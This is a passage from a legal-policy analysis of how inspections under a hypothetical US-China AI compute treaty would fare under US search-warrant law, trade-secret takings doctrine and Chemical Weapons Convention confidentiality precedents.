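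On their own, weak readings show only that a commercial data center is busy. They can still help establish probable cause when other evidence supports them, because a magistrate needs only a fair probability that a search will find evidence of a crime.

### Making the breach a federal crime

No federal law limits the size of a training run, and the draft's limits bind only governments. Before a magistrate could issue a criminal warrant, Congress would have to impose the limits on companies and attach criminal penalties, as it did for chemical weapons.

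The evidence the government needed in Texas would depend heavily on how Congress defined the crime. If only runs above 10^24 FLOP were criminal, the government would need evidence of the run's size, which the power readings cannot supply. If failing to report a run above 10^22 FLOP were also a crime, the government's task would be much easier, because a customer training on 10,000 chips would pass that threshold in 42 minutes and officials could check for themselves whether anyone had reported the run.

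### An informant whom nobody can question

The leading case on anonymous tips is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). Police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of selling drugs. The writer predicted that the wife would drive to Florida on May 3 and that the husband would fly down a few days later and drive the car back with drugs in the trunk. An officer learned that the husband had booked a flight for May 5. Federal agents watched him take it, spend the night in a motel room registered to his wife, and leave the next morning with a woman in a car heading north. A judge issued a search warrant based on the letter and these observations.

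The Illinois courts threw out the evidence under an older test, which required the police to show both how an informant knew the facts and why anyone should believe him. The Supreme Court reversed. It told judges to make "a practical, common-sense decision" based on all the circumstances, weighing an informant's honesty and source of knowledge together. The Court gave particular weight to details the police had confirmed independently.

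China's informant would start in a weaker position than the letter writer in *Gates* did. The accusation would come through a rival government that might want its observers inside an American data center. The FBI could easily confirm the building's address and the number of chips, but anyone might know these facts. The *Gates* letter was persuasive because it predicted movements that a stranger could not easily have guessed.

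The equivalent in Texas would be a statement naming the customer, the number of chips and the hour when the run would next save a copy of the model. If the provider's logs then matched the prediction, a magistrate could reasonably issue a warrant without learning the informant's name. Officials could seek those logs with a subpoena, and the customer would probably have no Fourth Amendment objection. But the provider could contest the subpoena, and a court might need longer than 24 hours to decide.

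### Foreign and classified evidence

The Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to warrant applications, so an FBI agent may repeat hearsay in the affidavit (the sworn statement that supports the application), including what Chinese diplomats told the State Department. Judges have accepted tips from foreign police forces with which the FBI regularly works, but an agent could hardly vouch for Chinese intelligence in the same way. The affidavit would also need to contain facts, because *Gates* kept the rule against relying on conclusions alone. A bare statement that a foreign government has reliable information would not be enough.

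How China obtained its evidence would matter less, because the Fourth Amendment does not restrain a foreign government acting without American help. This would be true even if China had stolen the power readings from the utility's computers. A false accusation would not necessarily invalidate the warrant. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant who challenges an affidavit must show that the officer who swore to it lied or was reckless about the truth.

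The best confirmation might be classified, such as an intercepted message showing that the informant worked on the run. The government could show it to the judge privately and ask the court to seal the affidavit, but the affidavit might later be unsealed. In *Indymedia Motion to Unseal* (2004), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sought the grounds for seizing the servers of Indymedia, a network of activist news sites. It argued that the public's right to see court records extends to search warrant affidavits, and it cited Fifth Circuit decisions, binding on federal judges in Texas, that call for great caution in sealing records. An intelligence agency might withhold its evidence to avoid that risk, and China might withhold the informant's statement for the same reason.

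### One customer among many

China's accusation identifies only a building, but the warrant must also describe what officers may search inside it. According to a U.S. Department of Justice manual on searching computers, the warrant may describe either records or the machines themselves.

A search for machines in a shared building can badly harm the other tenants. In April 2009, FBI agents investigating an alleged $6 million fraud against AT&T and Verizon searched a data center in Dallas. CIO's *When the FBI Raids a Data Center* reported that the warrant identified the target as Cabinet 24.02.900, which also held the servers of dozens of other businesses. *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* (Miller, 2009) reported that agents appeared to have taken every server in the facility, which housed equipment for about 50 businesses. One of them, Liquid Motors, managed inventory for car dealers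 and could not operate without its servers. *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI* (Zetter, 2009) reported that a federal court refused to order the servers returned.

James Aquilina, a former federal prosecutor, told CIO that officers usually work with a data center's operator to narrow a search. In Dallas they had less reason to, because the operator was a suspect. In the invented case, if only a customer were under suspicion, the operator could help officials find that customer's files and leave everyone else's alone.

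For an AI inspection, the warrant should describe records instead of server cabinets, because scheduling software can move a job from one group of chips to another. It could cover one customer's job logs, network logs and saved models between two dates. Those records may be mixed with other customers' files. In the Ninth Circuit, officers who cannot separate such files on site may seal or hold them until a magistrate approves a further search, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit En Banc Panel Affirms Fourth Amendment Principles*. Texas is outside the Ninth Circuit, but a judge there could write the same condition into the warrant.

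Police often take computers away to search them elsewhere, as The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, notes. The draft agreement forbids inspectors to remove data from a training facility, so they would have to sort the files on site while customers waited or let American officials hold the copies.

### The case under a criminal warrant

Under a statute like the one for chemical weapons, a magistrate should refuse a warrant based on China's evidence alone. The images and readings are consistent with lawful work, nothing confirms the informant's statement, and nobody has identified the customer. The FBI would need to find the customer in the provider's records, confirm that no one had reported the run, and look for signs of training in the logs.

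It might do this within a day if the provider cooperated. A company that refused to admit foreign inspectors might still hand over the records, since doing so could limit the search to one customer. If it fought the subpoena, the deadline would probably pass before the government had probable cause. The United States would then have broken its promise of access unless the treaty allowed for constitutional limits, as the CWC does.

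A refusal would also leave China's suspicion unresolved. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) treats both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and expects domestic opponents of an AI agreement to use any remaining doubt to demand more access. If a Texas judge ruled that the evidence was too weak, opponents in Beijing could use the unresolved suspicion to make that demand.

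### The case under an administrative warrant

The result depends on why the inspectors chose this building. If it was already due for a routine visit, the judge could issue a warrant without considering China's accusation. With one randomly timed visit a month, the inspectors would have about a 2% chance of arriving during a 14-hour run. They could still find the run afterward by comparing the job logs with the company's declarations.

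If officials moved the building up the list because of the accusation, they could no longer claim to have chosen it neutrally. They would then need specific evidence of a violation, the other ground in *Barlow's*, and one or two confirmed details from the informant might be enough. Congress could try to avoid the problem by requiring a visit to every accused site within a day. That rule would let the accuser, rather than American officials, choose the site, and no court has approved such an arrangement.

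The inspectors might also have to stop once they found evidence of a violation. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court held that officials who have probable cause to suspect arson need a criminal warrant to gather further evidence for a prosecution. If the Texas logs showed a forbidden run, American officials should apply for a criminal warrant before anyone opened the customer's code, and the logs would give them much better evidence than China had supplied.

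### The case under a closely regulated industry statute

Inspectors who needed no warrant could arrive within hours, perhaps while the run was still going. But this approach is the most likely to fail in court, because AI is lightly regulated. Even if large-scale training counted as a closely regulated industry, a hospital renting chips in the same building would not belong to it. The list of which customer used which chips also resembles the hotel guest records in *Patel*, which the police could not demand without giving the hotel owner a chance to object.

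If the company locked its doors, how quickly inspectors got in would depend on the remedy Congress had provided. A fine would not get them inside, and the run could end before a court ruled on an injunction. Forced entry would be faster, but the inspectors in *Dewey*, the mine case, had no authority to use it.

Changing a few of the invented facts would affect the three approaches differently:

| Changed fact | Criminal warrant | Administrative warrant | Closely regulated industry statute |
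|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's logs confirm the informant's predictions | A judge would probably issue it | A judge would probably issue it, even if no visit was due | No effect on the right to enter |
| The chips are in an undeclared warehouse | Failure to declare them could itself be the crime | No neutral plan covers the site | The owner could argue that it had no notice of inspections |
| One company owns and uses all the chips | Easier to describe the place, but no separate provider to confirm the accusation | Little effect | No unregulated customers to object |
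| Trusted sensors are already on the chips | An alarm could help to establish probable cause | An alarm could count as specific evidence | Harder to argue that surprise entry is necessary |
| Congress has not made the conduct a crime | Fails | Could still succeed | Could still succeed if other regulation is thorough enough |

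## Trade-secret rights against the government

A warrant would let inspectors into the Texas data center, but it would not settle who bears the loss if something they read there reaches a competitor. That question falls mainly under the Fifth Amendment. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property under the Takings Clause since 1984, so the government may have to pay for secrets it discloses. An owner can rarely use the clause to prevent the disclosure.

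### What in an AI facility is a trade secret

The federal definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers all kinds of technical and business information, including compilations, designs, methods, programs and codes, if the information is secret and reasonably well guarded. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, information is not secret if others who could profit from it can easily work it out by proper means.

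Applied to an AI facility, the definition gives roughly these results:

| Item | Trade secret? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights kept on the company's servers | Yes, if well guarded | A competitor with a copy could run the model without paying to train it |
| Weights released for download | No | Anyone can obtain them |
| Training code | Yes, for the company's own methods | Open-source components stay public |
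| Data mixture (the choice and proportions of training data) | Probably, if specific | A selection can be secret even if each source is public |
| Cluster design | Partly | The network layout may be secret, but the chips come from a catalog |
| Records of failed experiments | Probably | They would save a competitor from repeating the failures |
| Number of chips, power use, total FLOP | Usually a weak claim | These figures reveal little about how to build the model |
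| Employees' general skills | No | Workers may take these to their next job |

The trade-secret claim for cluster design has a parallel in chemistry. Carnahan noted that the internal layout of a chemical plant can be a valuable trade secret. For data, much of the claim depends on the level of detail disclosed. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh 2026) gives the example of a company with a new rule for filtering its data, which could disclose that it filters data without revealing the rule.

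Inspectors enforcing a cap on FLOP would mostly need chip counts and power readings, the information for which companies' trade-secret claims are weakest. Inspecting a whole lab would expose nearly everything else in the table.

A company can also lose its property right in a trade secret by disclosing the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. A company that admitted inspectors voluntarily would therefore need them to agree in writing to confidentiality before they entered.

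### Laws that punish or prevent disclosure

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations "to any extent not authorized by law". The penalty is dismissal and either a fine or up to a year in prison. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew the information was confidential, according to an archived Department of Justice manual, *Protection Of Government Property*.

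The Act also covers a few people outside the government, such as company employees on assignment to a federal agency, but it does not mention international inspectors. It would bind an American official escorting an inspection but not the foreign inspector. The Act also prohibits only disclosures "not authorized by law." The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. If Congress wrote that duty into law, an American official who handed over a company's saved models would commit no crime under the Act.

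The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) creates a different risk because it lets anyone request a federal agency's records. Its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper had requested data on individual stores' food-stamp payments. The Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Companies no longer had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the decision overturned more than forty years of precedent.

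Job logs and chip inventories should meet the *Argus Leader* test if the government promises confidentiality. According to a Department of Justice guide, some courts limit "trade secrets" under Exemption 4 to information about the productive process, but this matters little because the exemption also covers other confidential business information.

FOIA's Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold records but does not require it to. FOIA also applies only to federal agencies, so the public could not use it to request files from a foreign inspectorate, and Exemption 4 would not stop the inspectorate from publishing them.

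For chemical inspections, Congress went further. Section 6744 of the U.S. Code forbids the release of companies' confidential information under FOIA and punishes willful disclosure with up to five years in prison. These rules also cover employees of the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, although an inspector's immunity may prevent prosecution. The section allows disclosure to the OPCW and other parties as the treaty provides, to committees of Congress and to law enforcement. The government must also disclose information when it decides that disclosure is in the national interest, but it normally has to give the company 30 days' notice and, if the company objects, a hearing.

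The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 is broader in another way, because it applies to anyone. A person who steals a trade secret knowing it will benefit a foreign government can face 15 years in prison. But a company may not discover the theft until the inspector has gone home. Carnahan warned that the inspector's own country, which may gain most from the secret, might regard him as a hero.

### *Monsanto* and the importance of a promise

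In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered safety data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The data had cost more than $23.6 million to develop. The agency wanted to use the data to judge competitors' applications and to release some to the public.

The Court held that the data were property to the extent that Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. To decide whether the agency would be taking that property, it asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data. Congress had changed the pesticide law twice, so the answer depended on the date:

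| Date of submission | What the law provided | Would disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | A company could mark data as trade secrets, which the agency could not disclose or use for a competitor without consent | Yes, unless Monsanto received full compensation |
| After September 30, 1978 | The agency could use data for competitors on stated terms and disclose health and safety data | No |

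For the first period, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act. The Court replied that the Act penalizes officials for unauthorized disclosures but does not guarantee companies that the government will keep their data secret. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this point. For the last period, the Court reasoned that Monsanto knew the terms and voluntarily submitted its data in return for the right to sell pesticides.

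An AI statute that promised confidentiality would put companies in the same position as Monsanto in the middle period, and the government would owe them compensation if it broke the promise. The 1992 study by Stockton, Tanzman and Kellman suggested moving chemical companies toward Monsanto's position in the third period by having Congress amend existing regulatory laws to warn them that the OPCW might learn their secrets.

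Such a warning would be more effective for models that companies had not yet trained. A company that had spent a billion dollars on a model before the warning could argue that it never agreed to those terms. It could also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government demanded part of raisin growers' crops. The Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit like Monsanto's pesticide registration, and it contrasted raisins, a healthy snack, with dangerous pesticides. The government would argue that powerful AI models are more like pesticides.

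A foreign-policy purpose would not excuse the government from paying compensation. Carnahan points to *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which concerned the agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis and moved Americans' claims against Iran to an international tribunal. Justice Lewis Powell wrote separately that the government must compensate people whose claims it uses as "bargaining chips". An AI company could make the same argument about secrets the United States revealed to obtain access to Chinese laboratories.

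### Disclosing a secret recipe

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand in order of weight. The state could publish the lists if this could reduce public health risks. Federal law already required ingredient lists, but companies could submit them without naming brands.

The judges who ruled for the companies gave different reasons. Judge Juan Torruella used the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Publication would have destroyed the value of the recipes, which Massachusetts had long protected as trade secrets. He rejected the state's comparison with Monsanto's third period because the companies received only permission to keep selling a lawful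 product in exchange for their secrets.

An AI developer could use that reasoning to challenge a law that required it to disclose its training methods to stay in business. The precedent is strongest against laws that make trade secrets public. A training recipe would keep most of its value if inspectors read it and told no one, but might not if they reported it to a rival government. The decision binds federal courts only in New England and Puerto Rico, not in California or Texas.

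### When access itself is a taking

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned entry to property, not information. A California regulation let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that this was a taking, with no need for *Penn Central* balancing, because the state had taken the growers' right to keep people out. The limits on access affected only how much compensation the state owed.

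Read alone, that holding would make every mandatory inspection a taking. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, listed many inspection laws that he thought were now in doubt. Chief Justice John Roberts answered with three exceptions:

- An isolated trespass is a tort, meaning a civil wrong, not a taking.
- Owners have never had a right to exclude officials carrying out a search that the Fourth Amendment allows.
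- The government may make access for reasonable health and safety inspections a condition of a license or permit. Roberts's examples included inspections of nuclear material.

The second exception would cover most AI inspections. If a judge issued a valid warrant, the entry would not be a taking, though passing on what the inspectors learned might be. Permanent equipment is harder to defend. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Court held that a law forcing a landlord to accept a cable company's wires and boxes on her building was a taking, however small the equipment. An AI company could argue that a compulsory camera or meter is also a taking, unless it had accepted the device as a valid condition of a license.

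Compensation for access alone would be modest. New York had set the normal payment to landlords for cable equipment at $1. A challenge inspection that idled all 50,000 chips in the Texas data center for 84 hours, the CWC's usual limit, would cost $8.4 million in lost revenue if each chip rented for $2 an hour. A leaked model could cost its owner hundreds of times as much.

### xAI's challenge to California

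Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether the developer cleaned it. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation.

Hattingh separates two versions of that claim. The more ambitious version is that the law automatically takes xAI's property, as the access rule did in *Cedar Point*. He knew of no case where this argument had succeeded for trade secrets. The second version relies on the *Penn Central* factors. He doubts that a high-level summary would do xAI much harm, and he thinks developers in such a new industry could not reasonably have assumed they would stay unregulated.

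On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets. But xAI had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual, and it acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

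*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and developers must still publish their summaries.

The ruling is a poor guide to takings claims over inspections, because an inspector reading source code would learn much more than a reader of xAI's summary. But it does show that a company's pleadings must identify its secrets specifically enough to distinguish them from common knowledge in the field, which would be hard to do within the draft agreement's 24-hour deadline. AI companies could compile an inventory of their secrets in advance, ready to file with a court under seal.

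### Who pays under the Implementation Act

Before the CWC took effect, Carnahan expected companies to have trouble recovering compensation for stolen secrets. The United States could argue that the inspector or the OPCW had taken them, and that it had every reason to trust the OPCW's confidentiality rules. Congress removed that defense in section 103 of the Implementation Act, now section 6713 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The section treats anything an inspector does under color of the treaty as an action by the United States for a public purpose. The United States also cannot claim sovereign immunity, the rule that a government cannot be sued without its consent.

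A company may bring two kinds of claim. The first is for a taking and goes to the Court of Federal Claims, although district courts can also hear claims of up to $10,000. The company must notify the US National Authority at least a year before suing. During that year the Authority seeks redress through diplomacy and other means, and the filing deadline is paused.

The company must then produce enough evidence to support a finding that an OPCW official or inspector disclosed or took its proprietary information without authorization. If it does, the government must disprove the claim. In deciding whether the company has met its burden, the court considers the information's value, availability and significance, and the extent to which it is based on patents or trade secrets. The court also considers whether similar technology appeared elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection.

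The second kind of claim is for a tort, such as stealing a trade secret, and goes to a district court. It can cover conduct by American officials and OPCW inspectors. A company that urgently needs money might prefer this route because the one-year notice rule does not apply, but it would not get the help with the burden of proof. An American company can also sue a foreign person or business that received or used the stolen information.

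The government is supposed to recover what it pays. If a foreign country directed an inspector who is its national and refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General can sue that country in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. An inspector whose conduct made the United States liable faces at least ten years of sanctions, including blocked assets and a ban on American bank loans. If the inspector disclosed the information willfully and an American suffered a financial loss, the government must also refuse visas to the inspector and the inspector's spouse and minor children.

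Foreign governments that knowingly helped face at least five years of sanctions. The United States must end arms sales to them, restrict technology exports, oppose international loans and deny landing rights to airlines they own. The President can waive these sanctions for national security reasons or suspend them if the country pays full compensation.

Congress would need to pass a new law to apply this scheme to AI inspections, because section 103 covers only the CWC. It would also need to rethink the sanctions. The United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989, so threatening to cut them off would not deter it. Denying landing rights to China's state-owned airlines would hurt more, but China could retaliate, and a president trying to preserve the agreement might well grant a waiver.

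A more basic problem is that Section 103 shifts the burden of proof only when someone disclosed or took information without authorization, and the draft agreement might authorize sending a saved model to Beijing. The company would then have to rely on *Monsanto* and show what the government had promised it.

### What a leaked model is worth

Just compensation normally means market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts measure what the owner lost, not what the taker gained, so a foreign government's military advantage from a stolen model would not increase the award. Little market evidence exists for the value of a leading model's weights, because developers usually sell access to their best models and keep the weights.

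A court would probably have to estimate the value from costs or profits, and the two estimates can differ widely. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train, earns a profit of $300 million a month and will be replaced after 12 months, but its weights leak after four months.

One measure is what it would cost to train an equally good model on the day of the leak. Using the estimate in Scher and colleagues that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, and assuming that costs fall with it:

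$1 billion ÷ 3^(4/12) ≈ $690 million

The other measure is lost profit. If competition from the leaked copy halved the model's profit for the remaining eight months, the company would lose $1.2 billion. If the weights appeared online and wiped out the profit, it would lose $2.4 billion. Neither figure includes the harm to later models if the leak also revealed how the company trained this one.

The company would still have to prove that the leak came from the inspection. If its weights appeared online, the company could identify them by comparing them with its own copy, but that would not show who had copied them. If a government ran the model in secret, the company would have no leaked copy to compare. If only a training method had leaked, a competitor could say that it had found the method independently, which trade-secret law allows. xAI had a similar problem in a separate suit against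 OpenAI. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge dismissed the suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

### Whether money is enough

In *Monsanto*, the Court also held that an owner cannot obtain an injunction against a taking for public use if it can sue for compensation afterwards, which limits a company's power to stop a disclosure. *Philip Morris* is little help to a company seeking an injunction, because it concerned a state law that offered the companies no payment. An AI company that wants to keep inspectors out would therefore do better to rely on the Fourth Amendment.

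Stockton, Tanzman and Kellman favored damages for the CWC because an injunction could put the United States in breach of the treaty. Damages are a reasonable remedy for a few days' lost revenue but much less satisfactory for model weights. A young company whose value lay in one model could go bankrupt during the year's notice, before a court had begun to consider its takings claim.

A leak could also do harm well beyond the company. If criminals used a leaked model for cyberattacks, section 103 would compensate the developer for its lost property but not the victims of the attacks. A leak could also weaken the agreement, since whoever obtained the weights could train the model further on hidden chips.

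Carnahan proposed spreading the cost, partly to give governments a reason to enforce the confidentiality rules. He modeled this on NATO's system for damage by visiting troops, in which the host country pays the victim and the visitors' government reimburses 75%. If an AI agreement used the same split and a Chinese inspector caused the $1.2 billion loss, China would owe $900 million and the United States would bear $300 million. China would have to accept an American ruling on what its inspector had done, unless the two governments had agreed beforehand on a joint tribunal.

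## How the Chemical Weapons Convention protects business information, and where AI differs

Compensation helps a company only after its secrets have leaked. The CWC also tries to prevent leaks by limiting what inspectors may ask for, write down and carry away. These rules would work fairly well for an AI inspection if inspectors counted chips and checked job records, but badly if they read training code or handled model weights, which a thief can use as soon as he has a copy.

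### What the OPCW may collect and keep

The main rules are in the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex). The OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work on time, and it must specify as precisely as possible what a country has to show. If inspectors learn something unrelated to compliance, they may not record it.

Information is confidential if the country that supplied it designates it so, or if the Director-General judges that releasing it could damage that country or the treaty. The Annex does not let companies make this designation themselves, so an American company depends on its government to label its secrets.

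The treaty's members filled in the details in a policy on confidentiality, which the OPCW (2017) has since revised. The policy has three levels of classification, based on how much harm a disclosure would do. An AI inspectorate could use the same levels:

| Level | Harm from disclosure | Chemical examples | Possible AI equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some | General reports on verification; routine correspondence | Number of registered data centers |
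| Protected | Substantial | Unpublished information about production processes; facility agreements; inspection reports | A site's chip inventory; inspection reports |
| Highly Protected | Serious | Process flow diagrams; site photographs; customer lists | Training code; network layout; cloud customers' job logs |

The OPCW must share information with other governments when the treaty requires it, however highly the information is classified. Every party routinely receives the other parties' declarations and general reports on the results of verification. Beyond that, OPCW staff see only what they need for their work, and the OPCW stores information, as far as possible, in a form that does not identify the plant. By contrast, the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues requires its technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China.

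The most useful rule for an AI company allows plans, photographs and other documents that inspectors need only for one facility to stay locked up there. The OPCW expects this to happen with the most sensitive papers in most inspections. When it does, the OPCW has no copy to lose. An AI developer could similarly let inspectors read job logs on one of its own machines, in a room with no network connection, and take away only their conclusions.

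### What inspectors promise

Every OPCW staff member signs a secrecy agreement covering their employment and the five years after it. The Annex also forbids them, with no time limit, to disclose confidential information after they leave. The OPCW must give a country 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that country. Countries receive the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors in advance and can reject any of them, according to the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

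Five years of secrecy is short for a chemical process that a plant may run for decades, but it could outlast the value of much of what an inspector saw of an AI model, which a better one may replace within a year. The more serious gap is that the Annex does not stop an inspector from going to work for a competitor. Negotiators could add a waiting period, but they would need to put it in the treaty or a federal statute, because California, where many of the leading laboratories are, generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor.

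The secrecy duties were also written for inspectors who work for an international body. OPCW inspectors may not tell any government, including their own, what they learned. Under whole-lab inspection, the inspectors would come from the American and Chinese sides, and their job would be to reassure their own governments. The CWC's nearest equivalent is the observer whom an accusing country may send on a challenge inspection. That country is fully responsible for how its observer handles confidential information and must have penalties ready in case the observer discloses it. A similar clause could formally bind China, but China itself would have to enforce it.

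### Managed access

Managed access lets the inspected side shield sensitive items while still giving inspectors enough to judge compliance. In a challenge inspection, the team and the inspected country negotiate over which places the inspectors will enter and what they will do there. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex lists measures that the country may take:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
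- put shrouds over displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present;
- limit the inspectors to a given number or percentage of buildings or rooms, which they pick themselves;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

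In return, the country must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected breach. Letting the inspectors choose the rooms is a good compromise because the owner exposes only part of the site but does not know beforehand which part to clean up.

Section 6724 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code also excludes research, pricing and patent data from inspection "unless required by the Convention". It likewise excludes sales and marketing data other than shipment records, which can show where a chemical went. The exclusion seems to hold even when the government has a warrant, since the section mentions warrants only in a separate clause on the general scope of inspections.

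The words "unless required by the Convention" matter more for AI than for chemistry. If an AI treaty restricted research, an exclusion copied from this section would stop applying where companies wanted it. Companies that want their research kept out of an inspection would have to secure that protection in the treaty negotiations, before Congress started work on a statute.

### Carnahan's objection and what the treaty did about it

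Carnahan saw a draft of the confidentiality rules in 1991 and called them a welcome development, but he thought they would be ineffective without penalties for breaking them or compensation for the victims. The draft treaty gave inspectors the same protection from arrest that diplomats have. An international organization cannot imprison anyone, so the worst it could do to a staff member who stole information was dismiss him or withhold his pay, and a large enough bribe would make up for that.

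He first suggested that the OPCW adopt a clear policy of waiving an inspector's immunity whenever a country presented credible evidence of industrial espionage. He recognized that a government that disliked thorough inspections could fabricate a charge, and that inspectors who feared prosecution would become timid. A waiver might also come too late, after the inspector had left the country. The treaty could require the inspector's home country to prosecute or extradite him, but this would give governments a way to pressure their own citizens in the inspectorate.

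Carnahan therefore expected victims to care more about compensation than punishment. He thought a company might be able to sue the OPCW in an American court under the immunity laws of the time. But the company's lawyers could then demand the OPCW's internal documents, which would embarrass the United States, and he predicted that Congress would bar such suits. He proposed giving the OPCW complete immunity from damages suits in national courts in exchange for its members setting up a quick international procedure for paying claims.

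The final treaty's Confidentiality Annex states that the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, and it creates no claims procedure for companies. The Director-General has discretion to waive staff immunity after a serious breach, but the OPCW's own policy allows a waiver only once it has been established who was responsible and that damage resulted. The same policy leaves compensation to individual countries. An American company can claim against its own government because Congress provided for that in 1998, although the treaty did not require it.

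A company cannot start the OPCW's breach procedure either. The Director-General must investigate if a country makes an allegation or if the facts give reason to believe that someone broke the rules. He can suspend a suspect during the investigation and discipline a serving employee afterward. For a former employee, he himself can only issue a written censure, ban the person from working for the OPCW again, or withdraw benefits such as provident fund money.

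Disputes between a country and the OPCW can go to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of the treaty's five regions. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it reports the facts and makes nonbinding recommendations on what to do next. It can issue a binding award only in a dispute between two countries that have both agreed to one. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024) told members they would practice on a mock case that year.

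### The Douma leak

The best-known breach involved the OPCW's investigation of the 2018 chlorine attack in Douma, not a company's secrets. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), an internal assessment of two gas cylinders found there appeared on a website in May 2019, less than three months after the date on the document. That July, Director-General Fernando Arias opened an investigation into the disclosure.

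The OPCW's outside investigators interviewed 29 witnesses and blamed two former inspectors. The OPCW called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated", according to the February 2020 news report *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*. Neither man took part in the inquiry. Supporters in Russia and Syria regarded them as whistleblowers. Arias disagreed, saying they had acted because they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views, according to the Daily Herald. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* added that one of them had kept approaching OPCW staff after he left, trying to retain access to the case.

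No public case appears to involve an inspector who passed a chemical company's secrets to a competitor. That is mildly reassuring, though a successful thief would leave little trace, and a company that suspected a theft might keep quiet. The Douma case shows that an inspector may leak for reasons other than money, and that the OPCW could not make former staff answer questions. The OPCW took about seven months to report on the leak, during which anyone who had copied a set of model weights could have made as many more copies as they wanted.

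### Why chemical companies accepted inspections and drug companies did not

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the American chemical industry's main trade group, supported a chemical weapons treaty during negotiations. Carnahan noted that this support was conditional, because the association worried about permanent monitoring and about losing secrets worth millions of dollars. It still backed ratification in 1997, partly because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The association warned that the United States could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if it stayed out.

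The American drug industry responded differently to a similar proposal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and in 1995 its member countries began negotiating a protocol to add some. The drug makers' trade association, PhRMA, supported the ban on biological weapons but opposed routine visits to its members' plants. It would accept investigations only where there was evidence of a breach.

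Better confidentiality rules would probably not have changed its mind. The draft protocol repeated some of the CWC's promises almost word for word, including those to inspect in the least intrusive manner and to request only necessary information. But a drug company's secret may be a living strain of microbe, which an inspector could carry out on a swab and grow elsewhere. The protocol also posed no risk of trade losses as large as those that had worried chemical exporters.

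The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the drug industry was only one cause. The Bush administration said the protocol would endanger confidential business information. It also argued that inspections would not catch cheats, since a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample and use the same equipment for vaccines. It feared that visits would expose American biodefense research, and that the protocol would weaken export controls, which several developing countries wanted to relax. American agencies had disagreed about the protocol since the Clinton years.

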